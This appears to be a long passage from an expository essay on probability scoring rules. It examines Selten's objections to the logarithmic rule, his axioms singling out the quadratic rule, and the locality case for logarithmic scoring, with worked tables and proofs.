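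Wright and Leyton-Brown judged the models by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed choices. They set each model's parameters to maximize the likelihood of one part of the data, then scored it on the rest. The logarithm of a likelihood is the sum of the logarithmic scores for the individual choices, so this amounts to using the logarithmic rule, which d'Eon and colleagues think may be the most common choice in behavioural game theory. Selten acknowledged the connection with likelihood as a theoretical advantage but still found the rule "not really recommendable".

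Mitropoulos (2001) observed in *On the measurement of the predictive success of learning theories* that researchers had ranked theories of learning in games by a variety of methods. The paper used data from four games to check whether the rankings changed with the scoring rule and other parts of the method.

### A wrong zero

Suppose a theory says that everyone will choose the first of two actions, so $p = (1, 0)$. In one possible world the true distribution is $(0.999, 0.001)$, and the theory is wrong about one subject in a thousand. In another it is $(0, 1)$, and the theory is wrong about everybody. The expected losses are:

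| True distribution | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.999, 0.001) | infinite | 0.000002 |
| (0, 1) | infinite | 2 |

The quadratic loss differs by a factor of a million between the two worlds, while the logarithmic loss is infinite in both. Selten called the logarithmic rule insensitive for this reason. Its penalties are severe, but an infinite loss cannot increase, so it does not reflect how wrong the theory was.

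The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a theory gives some outcome $i$ a probability of zero, while its true probability $r_i$ is positive, and suppose the rule's score in that case is minus infinity. The theory's expected score is

$$V(p \mid r) = r_i \cdot (-\infty) + \text{the terms for the other outcomes}.$$

The product is minus infinity however small $r_i$ is, and the other terms cannot offset it because no score is plus infinity. The expected score of $p$ is therefore minus infinity. The expected score of the true distribution, $V(r \mid r)$, is finite because the true distribution gives zero probability only to outcomes that never happen, so the difference between the two expected scores, $L(p \mid r)$, is infinite.

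Selten's objection applies to every proper rule that scores minus infinity when an outcome with a stated probability of zero occurs. The logarithmic rule is the best known of these, and the rule implicit in boosting is another.

An infinite expected loss may not show up in the data. If the true probability of the second action is 0.1%, an experiment with 100 subjects has about a 90% chance of containing nobody who chooses it. The theory that assigned it zero probability then gets a perfect logarithmic score, better than that of a theory that assigned the true 0.1%. With 1,000 subjects, the chance of seeing no such choice falls to 37%, and a single such choice brings the theory's total score to minus infinity. The theory's score therefore depends heavily on how much data the experimenter collects.

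d'Eon and colleagues show what happens when the rare choice does turn up. In their example, 100 people choose among three actions, and 1, 19 and 80 of them choose the first, second and third. One prediction says that everybody will choose the second action. Another gives the three actions 0%, 20% and 80%, which is very nearly what happened. Adding a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each action one third makes the difficulty plainer. The losses below compare each prediction with the observed shares:

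| Prediction for the three actions | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | infinite | 1.30 |
| 0%, 20%, 80% | infinite | 0.0002 |
| One third each | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The logarithmic rule gives the hopeless prediction and the nearly perfect one the same score, and it ranks the uninformed guess above both. d'Eon and colleagues call this a serious problem, because in a large enough experiment every action is usually tried by someone. Some researchers avoid this by raising the zero probabilities slightly, but d'Eon and colleagues object that this adds an important new parameter and that the researchers are then no longer evaluating the original theory.

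They recommend the squared distance between the predicted and observed shares. It differs from the average quadratic score by an amount that depends only on the data, so the two rank theories the same way. However, they show that a whole family of measures meets their conditions, including the loss that belongs to the power rule with $\alpha = 1.001$, whose scores are almost logarithmic except very close to zero. So the problem of wrongly predicting a probability of zero is a reason to want a finite penalty, but it gives little help in deciding how large that penalty should be.

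### Very small positive probabilities

Selten's second complaint concerns theories that give every outcome a positive probability. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* restates the definition of hypersensitivity precisely. A rule is hypersensitive if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $M > 0$, there are two distributions $p$ and $r$ such that both give every outcome a positive probability, the straight-line distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$, and $L(p \mid r)$ is at least $M$.

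To prove that the logarithmic rule has this property, fix a true distribution $r = (1-\delta, \delta)$ with $\delta$ small, and let the theory predict $p = (1-\eta, \eta)$ with $\eta$ smaller still. The distance between the two is less than $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, so choosing $\delta$ small enough keeps it below any $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is

$$L(p \mid r) = \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{\eta} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-\eta}.$$

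As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero with $\delta$ fixed, the first term grows without limit, while the second tends to $(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)$, a small negative number. So for any $M$, some positive $\eta$ makes the loss larger than $M$, even though the two distributions are still within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

Selten mistakenly writes the loss here as $L(r \mid p)$, but the argument needs $L(p \mid r)$. By Selten's own definition, $L(r \mid p)$ is the loss from predicting $r$ when $p$ is true. In this construction that loss can never exceed $-\ln(1-\delta)$, which is about 0.01 when $\delta$ is 0.01. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, restates the definition in the same order, with the stated distribution before the bar and the true one after it.

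Take a true probability of 0.01 and two theories that put it at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$:

| Stated probability | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.059 | 0.0002 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.174 | 0.0002 |

Both theories are off by almost exactly one percentage point, so the quadratic rule penalizes them almost equally. Under the logarithmic rule, the second theory's loss is about three times the first's.

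The usual approximation for small errors, half the threshold weight at the true probability times the squared error, misses this effect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses the same weight to measure a rule's sensitivity. Here the approximation gives an expected logarithmic loss of about 0.005 for both theories, far below the true figures, because it treats the curve as bending equally sharply from the true probability to the forecast, while the logarithmic curve bends more sharply as it nears zero.

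Selten objected that there is usually no good theoretical reason to favour $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$, yet the difference can decide which of two theories wins. The formula for costly mistakes is a good example. Doubling $\lambda$ turns $10^{-5}$ into $10^{-10}$, and the evidence for the value of $\lambda$ may come entirely from choices in which both actions were common.

McCutcheon replies that small probabilities are often well justified. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways, and even the most likely may have a probability of only about $2^{-30}$, but a forecaster can reach that figure by multiplying ordinary probabilities for single matches. Similarly, if a laboratory subject makes twenty choices between two actions, a theory that gives each action a 50% chance every time justifiably assigns every possible sequence a probability of about one in a million.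 Selten's reason applies to small probabilities that arise in other ways, such as the chance that a subject misreads the instructions or picks an action no theory can explain.

Even there, uncertainty about how small a probability is gives a forecaster no reason to state the smallest candidate. Suppose someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-10}$. Their overall probability is the average of the two, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and if the event happens their logarithmic penalty is 12.2, only 0.7 more than if they had stated $10^{-5}$. This answers Selten's objection when a person chooses the number, but a formula with a fixed $\lambda$ does not average this way unless the theorist builds it in.

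### How small the numbers have to be

The hypersensitivity theorem shows that losses can be arbitrarily large between arbitrarily close distributions, but not how extreme the probabilities must be for this to happen. In the example with a true probability of 0.01, the theory that assigned $10^{-10}$ was too low by a factor of a hundred million, yet its expected loss was only 0.174. A theory that assigns 50% to a certain event has a loss of 0.69.

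The formula for $L(p \mid r)$ gives the stated probability at which the expected loss reaches 1:

| True probability | Stated probability that gives an expected loss of 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 10% | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $1.4 \times 10^{-46}$ |
| 0.1% | $1.9 \times 10^{-438}$ |

The loss is roughly the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the stated one. For a loss of about 1, that logarithm must be about 100 when the true probability is 1%, and about 1,000 when it is 0.1%. So the closer the two distributions are, the more absurdly small the stated probability must be before the loss becomes large. The theorem is true, but no sensible theory would produce the extreme cases in which nearly identical distributions give a large loss.

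McCutcheon makes a similar point with a coin toss that has a third outcome, "other", which covers the coin landing on its edge or flying off into space. If "other" has a true probability of $10^{-5}$, stating $10^{-10}$ instead raises the expected loss by about 0.0001, and stating $10^{-50}$ raises it by about 0.001. The increase reaches 1 only when the stated probability is about $10^{-43{,}000}$. McCutcheon's example of an excessively low estimate is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, which would raise the expected loss by about 23,000, and McCutcheon thinks anyone who states such a number deserves the loss.

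Selten's worry is stronger when applied to the penalty after the rare event happens than to the expected loss. When the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is 11.5 for a theory that assigned it probability $10^{-5}$ and 23.0 for one that assigned it $10^{-10}$. Experimenters compare theories on recorded choices, and a few hundred of these can include one such rare event.

Suppose theory A gives a strange choice in one game a probability of $10^{-5}$ and theory B gives it $10^{-10}$. In a second game, which provides most of the information in the experiment, 60% of subjects choose the left-hand action. Theory B correctly predicts 60%, while theory A predicts 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, if one subject makes the strange choice, A moves 11.5 points ahead. B gains an average of 0.020 points per choice in the second game, so it needs about 570 choices there to catch up. Under the quadratic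 rule, the strange choice puts A only 0.00004 points ahead, and B gains an average of 0.02 points per choice in the second game.

This example fairly illustrates what Selten feared, without needing a probability as small as $10^{-46}$. But it depends on B's probability being very inaccurate. If the strange choice turns up once in several hundred decisions, its true frequency is probably nearer 0.1% than $10^{-10}$, and both theories were badly wrong about it. Whether a theory that gives bad probabilities for blunders and good ones for ordinary choices should rank below a theory that does the reverse depends on what the experimenter wants the theory for.

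An older, purely practical objection than Selten's also comes from the size of single penalties. McCutcheon quotes Shuford, Albert and Massengill, whose 1966 article provided one of the main arguments for the logarithmic rule. They asked "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" McCutcheon answers that the rule is easy enough to use, since even a one-in-a-trillion surprise receives a penalty of only about 40 bits, or 27.6 on the natural-logarithm scale used here. This deals with small positive probabilities. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens still receives an infinite penalty, which McCutcheon considers reasonable.

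### Two faults that can occur separately

A rule can be insensitive without being hypersensitive. Suppose we give a score of minus infinity to any forecast that assigned exactly zero probability to the outcome that occurred, and otherwise keep the quadratic rule. The new rule is still strictly proper, because forecasters who believe an outcome is possible have even more reason not to say zero, and those who believe it is impossible expect to lose nothing by saying so. It is insensitive because a forecast that wrongly gives an outcome zero probability has an infinite expected loss, whatever the true probabilities are. But it is not hypersensitive, because a forecast of $10^{-10}$ for the outcome that occurred still gets the ordinary quadratic penalty of no more than 2.

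A proper rule that accepts forecasts of zero and is hypersensitive because of small stated probabilities must also score a wrong forecast of zero at minus infinity. If its penalties grew without limit as the stated probability approached zero but were finite at zero itself, someone who believed the event had a sufficiently small chance would do better by stating zero.

The power rule with $\alpha = 1.001$ has neither fault by Selten's definitions, since its largest penalty is 1001. For the theory that wrongly predicts $(1, 0)$, it gives an expected loss of about 1 when the truth is $(0.999, 0.001)$ and 1001 when the truth is $(0, 1)$, so it separates a near miss from a total failure. But for theories that assign probabilities $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$ to an event whose true probability is 0.01, the expected losses are 0.059 and 0.172, practically the same as under the logarithm. Anyone who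 shares Selten's view that no evidence supports such differences should object to this rule as well.

Selten's definition of hypersensitivity therefore does not capture his objection. It counts a rule as hypersensitive if the expected losses between neighbouring distributions without zeros can grow without limit, however small the probabilities at which this happens. His stated reason concerns how large a difference a rule makes between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$, and a bounded rule can make that difference large too.

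### A value judgment

In the passages that McCutcheon quotes, Selten objected that the logarithmic rule is "too sensitive" to differences between very small probabilities, and that it makes calling an extremely improbable event impossible "an unforgivable sin". He described this as a value judgment built into the rule and found it unacceptable, but he did not claim that the rule is mathematically defective.

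If Selten's objection is a value judgment, the two properties only describe what the logarithmic rule does. To show that the rule is wrong, Selten also needs the premise that scorers ought not to care so much about small probabilities. Neyman recommends the rule to people who do care, because of the same behaviour.

The quadratic rule also contains a value judgment. Under it, a theory that assigns zero probability to a 1% event loses 0.0002 on average, as much as a theory that assigns 50% to an event whose true probability is 51%. That seems sensible for an experimenter who wants to know roughly how subjects divide between two gambles. But it is a drawback for someone interested in the 1% event, because the rule barely penalizes a theory for ruling that event out. Under the logarithmic rule, assigning 50% instead of 51% also loses 0.0002 on average, while assigning $10^{-5}$ instead of 1%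 loses about 300 times as much.

Selten's definition of hypersensitivity already assumes the quadratic rule's measure of closeness. It counts two distributions as close when the straight-line distance between them is small, and the square of that distance is the expected loss under the quadratic rule. By this measure, 1% and $10^{-10}$ are close. But they differ by a factor of a hundred million, so someone who compares probabilities by their ratio would expect a good rule to treat them very differently. Suppose closeness instead means that every true probability is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the stated one. Then the expected logarithmic loss is at most $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the logarithmic rule is not hypersensitive by that measure.

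Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, treats Selten's complaints as intuitions about how sensitive a rule should be. He suggests that authors weigh such intuitions differently partly because they have different examples in mind, and the features of those examples do not always generalise. Selten's own examples come from experiments in which theories are rough, rare choices are often accidents, and leaving them out of a theory does little harm. The case against the logarithmic rule is reasonable in that setting, but it is weaker where evidence supports the small probabilities or where the rare outcome is the one that matters.

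## Selten's four axioms and why they leave only the quadratic rule

To support this value judgment, Selten's 1998 article set out four axioms, properties that a scoring rule should have, and proved that only the quadratic rule satisfies them all, apart from changes of scale. An earlier version, a Bonn discussion paper from October 1996, needed five axioms for the same result. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the quadratic rule, whatever they think about small probabilities.

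### The axioms and the reasons for them

Under the axiom of symmetry, renumbering the outcomes changes nothing. If $\pi$ moves outcome $i$ to position $\pi(i)$, and $\pi p$ is the forecast with its probabilities moved in the same way, then

$$S(\pi p, \pi(i)) = S(p, i).$$

An experimenter can list the two actions in a game as "left, right" or "right, left", and the order should not affect any theory's score.

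Elongation invariance concerns the length of the list. Adding an outcome to which the forecast gives zero probability leaves the scores for all the other outcomes as they were:

$$S\big((p_1,\dots,p_n,0),\, i\big) = S\big((p_1,\dots,p_n),\, i\big) \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

Suppose a theory predicts that 70% of subjects will choose left, 30% will choose right, and none will refuse to choose. If a subject chooses left, the theory should get the same score whether or not the experimenter lists "refuses to choose" as a possible outcome.

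Incentive compatibility is strict properness, so $L(p \mid r)$ is positive whenever $p$ differs from $r$, and a theory that gives the true probabilities has a higher expected score than any theory that gives different ones.

The last axiom, neutrality, is the unusual one. It requires that

$$L(p \mid r) = L(r \mid p)$$

for every pair of distributions, so that predicting $p$ when $r$ is true costs as much as predicting $r$ when $p$ is true. Selten's reason is fairness between theories. Suppose exactly one of two theories is right and nobody knows which. The expected score loss of the wrong theory measures how far it is from the truth. Selten held that this distance should not depend on which of the two happens to be right, because otherwise the rule would favour one of them before any data came in.

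### Why no penalty can be infinite

If scores may be minus infinity, as under the logarithmic rule, the proof must first rule this out. Suppose there are two outcomes and the forecast $(0,1)$ scores minus infinity when outcome 1 occurs. We can compare it with the forecast $(0.5, 0.5)$.

By symmetry, the 50–50 forecast has the same score $c$ whichever outcome occurs. This $c$ must be finite. Under a proper rule, someone who believes 50–50 cannot expect more than $c$ from any report, so if $c$ were minus infinity, every forecast would have to score minus infinity on at least one of the two outcomes, and no comparison between forecasts would mean anything. The two losses are then

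$$L\big((0,1) \mid (0.5,0.5)\big) = c - \big[0.5 \cdot (-\infty) + 0.5\, S((0,1),2)\big] = \infty,$$

$$L\big((0.5,0.5) \mid (0,1)\big) = S((0,1),2) - c.$$

No score is plus infinity, so the second loss is finite and the rule violates neutrality. Under the logarithmic rule, the two losses are infinity and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The rule implicit in boosting also violates neutrality, with losses of infinity and 1.

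### Solving for the scores

Let $e_i$ be the forecast that gives outcome $i$ a probability of 100%. By symmetry and elongation invariance, this forecast scores $a$ if outcome $i$ occurs and $b$ if any other outcome does, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every $i$ and for any number of outcomes. Properness makes $a$ larger than $b$, because someone certain of an outcome must expect a higher score for reporting that certainty than for claiming to be certain of a different outcome. We can choose the scale and the additive constant freely, so we set $a = 1$ and $b = -1$.

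Now apply neutrality to $e_i$ and an arbitrary forecast $p$. If outcome $i$ is certain and the theory predicts $p$, the loss is

$$L(p \mid e_i) = 1 - S(p,i).$$

If $p$ is true and the theory is certain of outcome $i$, it scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and −1 otherwise, which averages $2p_i - 1$. Writing $G(p)$ for the expected score of $p$ when $p$ is true, the loss is

$$L(e_i \mid p) = G(p) - 2p_i + 1.$$

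Neutrality makes the two losses equal, so

$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - G(p).$$

The only unknown left is $G(p)$, and it is itself an average of the scores. Multiply the equation by $p_i$ and add over all outcomes. The left side becomes $G(p)$, and the right side becomes $2\sum_i p_i^2 - G(p)$, so $G(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$. Therefore

$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is the quadratic rule without the constant −1 that makes a perfect forecast score zero. With other values of $a$ and $b$, the same steps give $\tfrac{a-b}{2}$ times this score plus $\tfrac{a+b}{2}$.

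The quadratic rule satisfies the axioms. Its formula treats all outcomes alike, and an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the sum of squares. Its expected loss is the squared distance $\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2$, which is positive when $p$ and $r$ differ and stays the same when they are swapped.

### Opposite mistakes under different rules

To see what neutrality excludes, suppose one theory predicts that subjects will split evenly between two actions, and another predicts that 99% will choose the first. Either theory might be true. The expected losses below use the power rule in the rescaled form that approaches the logarithm.

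| Rule | Theory says 99%, truth is 50% | Theory says 50%, truth is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Power, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Spherical | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the overconfident theory loses on average two and a half times as much when it is wrong as the vague theory does. If subjects really divide evenly, half of them take the action to which the overconfident theory gave a 1% chance. The theory scores 3.91 points less than the true theory on each of these subjects and only 0.68 more on each of the others. If 99% is right, the vague theory scores 0.68 less than the true theory on 99 subjects in 100 and 3.91 more on the remaining one.

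With 100 subjects, then, the vague theory leads by an average of 161 points if it is right, while the overconfident one leads by an average of only 64 if it is right. Selten had this kind of bias in mind. The spherical rule is biased the other way, against the vague theory, so a rule can fail neutrality without penalizing small probabilities severely.

The direction of the bias depends on the threshold weights. In the frost farmer example, swapping the forecast and the truth leaves the same farmers choosing wrongly, but the ones with thresholds nearest the forecast lose the most. A rule that puts more weight near 99% than near 50% therefore gives a larger loss when the forecast is 99% and the truth is 50% than when the two are swapped. The logarithmic weight is about 101 at 99% and 4 at 50%, while the spherical weight is about 1 at 99% and 2.8 at 50%.

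### Savage's result for two outcomes

For yes-or-no events, Selten's conclusion was already known. Bickel notes that Savage showed in 1971 that the quadratic rule is the only one with a symmetric loss when there are two outcomes. In Gneiting and Raftery's version, a symmetric expected score loss for two outcomes must be a linear function of $(p-r)^2$.

The threshold weights give a short proof for any smooth rule. Let $p$ be below $r$. Neutrality requires

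$$\int_p^r (r-q)\,w(q)\,dq = \int_p^r (q-p)\,w(q)\,dq.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $r$ gives

$$\int_p^r w(q)\,dq = (r-p)\,w(r).$$

Differentiating this with respect to $p$ gives $-w(p) = -w(r)$. The weight is therefore the same at every threshold, so the rule is quadratic.

This argument never uses a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, whereas Selten's proof applies neutrality only to pairs in which one forecast is certain of an outcome. Requiring neutrality for either kind of pair is enough to exclude the logarithmic rule. But if we require it only between forecasts that contain no zeros, a modified quadratic rule is still allowed. This rule keeps the quadratic scores but gives minus infinity when an outcome forecast at exactly zero occurs. It breaks the full axiom because forecasting zero for an outcome that can happen has an infinite expected loss, while giving a positive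 probability to an outcome that can't happen has a finite one.

Savage's result does not settle the case of three or more outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, $p^3 + (1-p)^3$ equals $1 - 3p + 3p^2$, so the power rule with $\alpha = 3$ gives an event that happens a penalty of $3(1-p)^2$. This is the quadratic rule on a different scale, so it passes the neutrality test for two outcomes. With three outcomes, a theory that predicts one third each when everyone takes the first action has an expected loss of $8/9$ under the power rule with $\alpha = 3$. A theory that predicts the first action with certainty when the true probabilities are one third each has an expected loss of $10/9$. Because these losses differ, the rule fails the neutrality test and is excluded by Selten's theorem, though not by Savage's.

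### Without neutrality

If we drop neutrality, nearly all the familiar scoring rules satisfy the remaining three axioms. The logarithmic rule, the spherical rule and every power rule are strictly proper and treat all outcomes alike, and adding an outcome with probability zero doesn't change their other scores. The same is true of any rule built by summing one strictly convex function over the outcomes' probabilities, provided the function is zero at zero. The three axioms therefore allow infinitely many rules, some with bounded penalties and some with unbounded ones.

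Replacing neutrality with another condition selects different rules. Bickel describes a weaker condition, called effectiveness, that Friedman proposed before Selten. It requires that forecasts with higher expected scores be closer to the true probabilities under some measure of distance, which by definition is the same in both directions. Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules are effective and conjectured that the logarithmic rule is not effective under any distance. For the spherical rule, the distance is the angle between the vectors of forecast and true probabilities. A rule can therefore rank forecasts by distance and still penalize opposite mistakes differently.

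A small change to the neutrality axiom can also lead to a different rule. Jose's *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* (2009) derives the spherical rule from axioms, and d'Eon and colleagues describe the decisive one as a neutrality axiom different from Selten's.

It is easy to construct a neutrality condition that has this effect. Instead of comparing the losses themselves, compare each loss as a share of the score that the true distribution expects, and fix the scale so that a certain forecast scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Now repeat Selten's calculation. If outcome $i$ is certain, the theory that predicts $p$ loses a share of $1 - S(p,i)$. If $p$ is true, the theory that is certain of outcome $i$ loses a share of $1 - p_i / G(p)$. Setting the two equal gives

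$$S(p,i) = \frac{p_i}{G(p)},$$

and averaging over the outcomes gives $G(p)^2 = \sum_i p_i^2$. This is the spherical rule. In the example with 50% and 99%, the wrong theory loses 28.6% of the true theory's expected score in both directions. A scorer who finds it obvious that opposite mistakes should cost the same must therefore also say whether "the same" refers to points or to proportions.

d'Eon and colleagues did without neutrality altogether. One of their axioms applies when one prediction is at least as close to the truth as another for every action, and strictly closer for some. The closer prediction must then have the lower expected loss. This is harder to dispute than neutrality, because it compares two wrong predictions only when one is better in every respect. The price is that it does not single out one rule.

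### Without elongation invariance

Without elongation invariance, the proof still works for each number of outcomes separately and always gives the quadratic rule, but the scale may change with the number of outcomes.

Bickel, for example, rescales the quadratic rule so that a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of equal probabilities scores 0, which makes it easier to compare with other rules. On that scale, a 50–50 forecast for two outcomes scores 0. If we add a third outcome and give it zero probability, the same forecast scores 0.25, because it now rules out one of the outcomes.

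*The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) gives a second example, from a branch of philosophy that judges a person's degrees of belief by how close they are to the truth. One version of the quadratic rule in that field scores only the probabilities of the individual outcomes. Another also scores the probability of every combination of outcomes, such as "sunshine or rain". Both versions have symmetric losses, so by Selten's theorem one must be a multiple of the other. The second is $2^{n-2}$ times the first, where $n$ is the number of outcomes, so adding an outcome doubles every penalty, even if everyone agrees that the outcome cannot happen.

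The scale makes no difference when every game in the data has the same number of actions, but it can change which theory does better when the number varies. Suppose theory A has an expected quadratic loss of 0.10 in a game with two actions and 0.04 in a game with four, while theory B has losses of 0.05 and 0.08. With one scale for both games, B has the lower total, 0.13 against 0.14. Bickel's scale multiplies the losses by 2 and 4/3, which widens B's lead. Grading every combination multiplies them by 1 and 4, and A then has the lower total, 0.26 against 0.37. Elongation invariance excludes both Bickel's scale and the grading of every combination, but it has no bearing on the choice between the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

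### Without symmetry

Without symmetry, the scorer may weight the outcomes differently. Choose a positive number $k_i$ for each outcome, and let a forecast's penalty be

$$k_i(1-p_i)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} k_j p_j^2.$$

The expected loss is $\sum_i k_i (p_i - r_i)^2$. It stays the same if $p$ and $r$ are swapped, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution. This rule satisfies all of Selten's axioms except symmetry.

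Suppose the outcomes are dry weather, rain and flood, with weights of 1, 1 and 10 and true probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. A forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% moves ten percentage points from rain to dry weather, for an expected loss of 0.02. A forecast of 60%, 40% and 0% moves them from flood to dry weather, for an expected loss of 0.11. The ordinary quadratic rule gives 0.02 for both. So a scorer who cares especially about one outcome can give it more weight without giving up neutrality. For a yes-or-no event, the weights change only the scale of the loss, because any error in the probability of "yes" comes with an equal error in the probability of "no".

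A general result about convex functions explains why the squares remain. The expected loss under a smooth proper rule is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent plane. Nielsen, Boissonnat and Nock proved in *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) that a Bregman divergence is symmetric exactly when the function's second derivatives are constant. The function's surface may bend more in some directions than in others, but it must bend the same way at every point. For many outcomes, this is the counterpart of a constant threshold weight. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) states the same result as a fact about distance, that the only symmetric Bregman divergence is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which can weight directions differently.

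### With less than properness

Selten remarks that a single inequality can replace the properness axiom, even though the theory of scoring rules rests on properness. The inequality, written $a > b$ in the proof, requires a forecast made with probability 1 to score more when it is right than when it is wrong.

The 2020 essay assumes only neutrality and that all certain forecasts have the same finite score $a$ when right and the same finite score $b$ when wrong. The same derivation then gives the quadratic rule, without assuming that honest forecasts have the best expected score. If $a$ is greater than $b$, strict properness follows. If $a$ equals $b$, every forecast has the same score. If $a$ is less than $b$, the quadratic rule is reversed and rewards forecasts that are far from the truth.

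The essay also does not assume additivity, the claim that the penalty for a set of beliefs is the sum of the penalties for each belief. Philosophers who defend the quadratic rule often start from that assumption. In the essay, additivity also follows from the axioms, because they leave only the quadratic rule, whose penalty is such a sum.

### Neutrality by itself

We can also drop symmetry, elongation invariance and properness, and keep only neutrality and finite scores. Let $d_{ij}$ be the loss from being certain of outcome $j$ when outcome $i$ is bound to happen. By neutrality, $d_{ij} = d_{ji}$. Adding a constant to all the scores for one outcome changes no expected loss, so we can set the score of every perfect forecast to zero. The forecast $e_j$, which is certain of outcome $j$, then scores $-d_{ij}$ when outcome $i$ occurs.

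Neutrality between $e_i$ and an arbitrary forecast $p$ now gives

$$-S(p,i) = G(p) + \sum_j p_j d_{ij}.$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ and adding over the outcomes, as in Selten's proof, gives $G(p) = -\tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k d_{jk}$, and therefore

$$S(p,i) = \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k d_{jk} - \sum_j p_j d_{ij}.$$

A scorer who accepts neutrality can therefore choose only the losses $d_{ij}$ between forecasts that give a single outcome probability 1. There is one such loss for two outcomes and three for three outcomes, and these losses determine the score of every other forecast. The scores are always second-degree polynomials in the probabilities, so no choice of losses produces the logarithmic rule or an unbounded penalty.

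Some tables that break symmetry are sensible. If the outcomes are cold, mild and hot weather, the scorer may want a forecast of "certainly hot" on a cold day to be penalized twice as much as "certainly mild". A table that sets the loss at 1 for each step along this scale does this and gives a strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery study the same construction for forecasts of numbers such as temperatures, with $d_{ij}$ based on the distance between two values, and call it the energy score. Selten justifies symmetry on the grounds that the numbering of the outcomes is arbitrary, which does not apply to outcomes with a natural order.

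Other tables lead to improper rules. Suppose that the penalty for an error of one step is still 1 but the penalty for an error of two steps is 8. Someone certain of mild weather scores 0 by saying so. If they instead give cold and hot 50% each, the formula gives a score of $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 - 1 = 1$ when the weather turns out mild, so they do better by misreporting their belief. Symmetry excludes tables of this kind, which is why Selten could reduce properness to one inequality. Without symmetry, that inequality is not enough, and the scorer has to require properness in full.

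Symmetry makes all the table's entries equal, elongation invariance keeps their shared value the same for longer lists, and properness makes that value positive. Only neutrality produces the squares and the finite penalties, and it is the only axiom the logarithmic rule violates. The theorem is therefore only as strong an argument against the logarithmic rule as the case for penalizing opposite mistakes equally.

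## The case for the logarithmic rule

Defenders of the logarithmic rule also have a uniqueness theorem, based on locality, the requirement that a score depend only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Anyone who accepts locality must therefore accept unlimited penalties, which neutrality rules out. Defenders add that logarithmic scores are meaningful outside scoring theory because they measure evidence, information and gambling returns.

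### Only the actual outcome counts

Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%, and the first outcome occurs. The scores are:

| Rule | Forecast 50–50–0 | Forecast 48–26–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Spherical | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic | −0.69 | −0.73 |

The quadratic and spherical rules here favour the forecaster who thought the actual outcome less likely. Apart from the constant, the quadratic score, $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$, is a reward of twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus a penalty, $\sum_j p_j^2$. The penalty is the same whatever happens, and it is larger for forecasts concentrated on few outcomes. Without it, the score would reduce to the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. The 50–50–0 forecast scores lower because its reward is only 0.04 higher, while its penalty is 0.13 higher.

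The reversals get worse with more outcomes. Suppose there are eleven, and one forecaster gives the actual outcome 25% and one wrong outcome 75%. A second forecaster gives the actual outcome zero and each of the other ten 10%. Their quadratic penalties are 1.125 and 1.10, so the second forecaster scores better despite having called the actual outcome impossible.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a rule "implausible" if such reversals can occur however large the ratio between the two probabilities. Du proves that the power rules and a family containing the spherical rule are implausible for forecasts of a quantity such as a temperature. Such a forecast is a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the observed value. One of Du's examples compares a bell curve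 centred on −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a bell curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is −4, the first curve has a height of 0.108 and the second about $10^{-11}$. The quadratic scores are −0.35 and −0.28, so the second forecast scores higher even though its centre is seven units from the outcome. This happens because the quadratic score subtracts less for a more spread-out curve.

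McCutcheon gives an example meant to show that such differences are irrelevant as well as odd. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, rolls a die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks it has a one-half chance. Their forecasts for "heads", "tails and six" and "tails and not six" are therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for Amy and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for Beatrice. If the coin lands heads, the quadratic penalty is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die.

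The 0.005 is uninformative when the die stayed in the box. A defender of the quadratic rule can answer that Amy receives a slightly higher penalty for a bolder opinion about the die and would recover it on average if the opinion were right, but that only explains why the rule is still proper.

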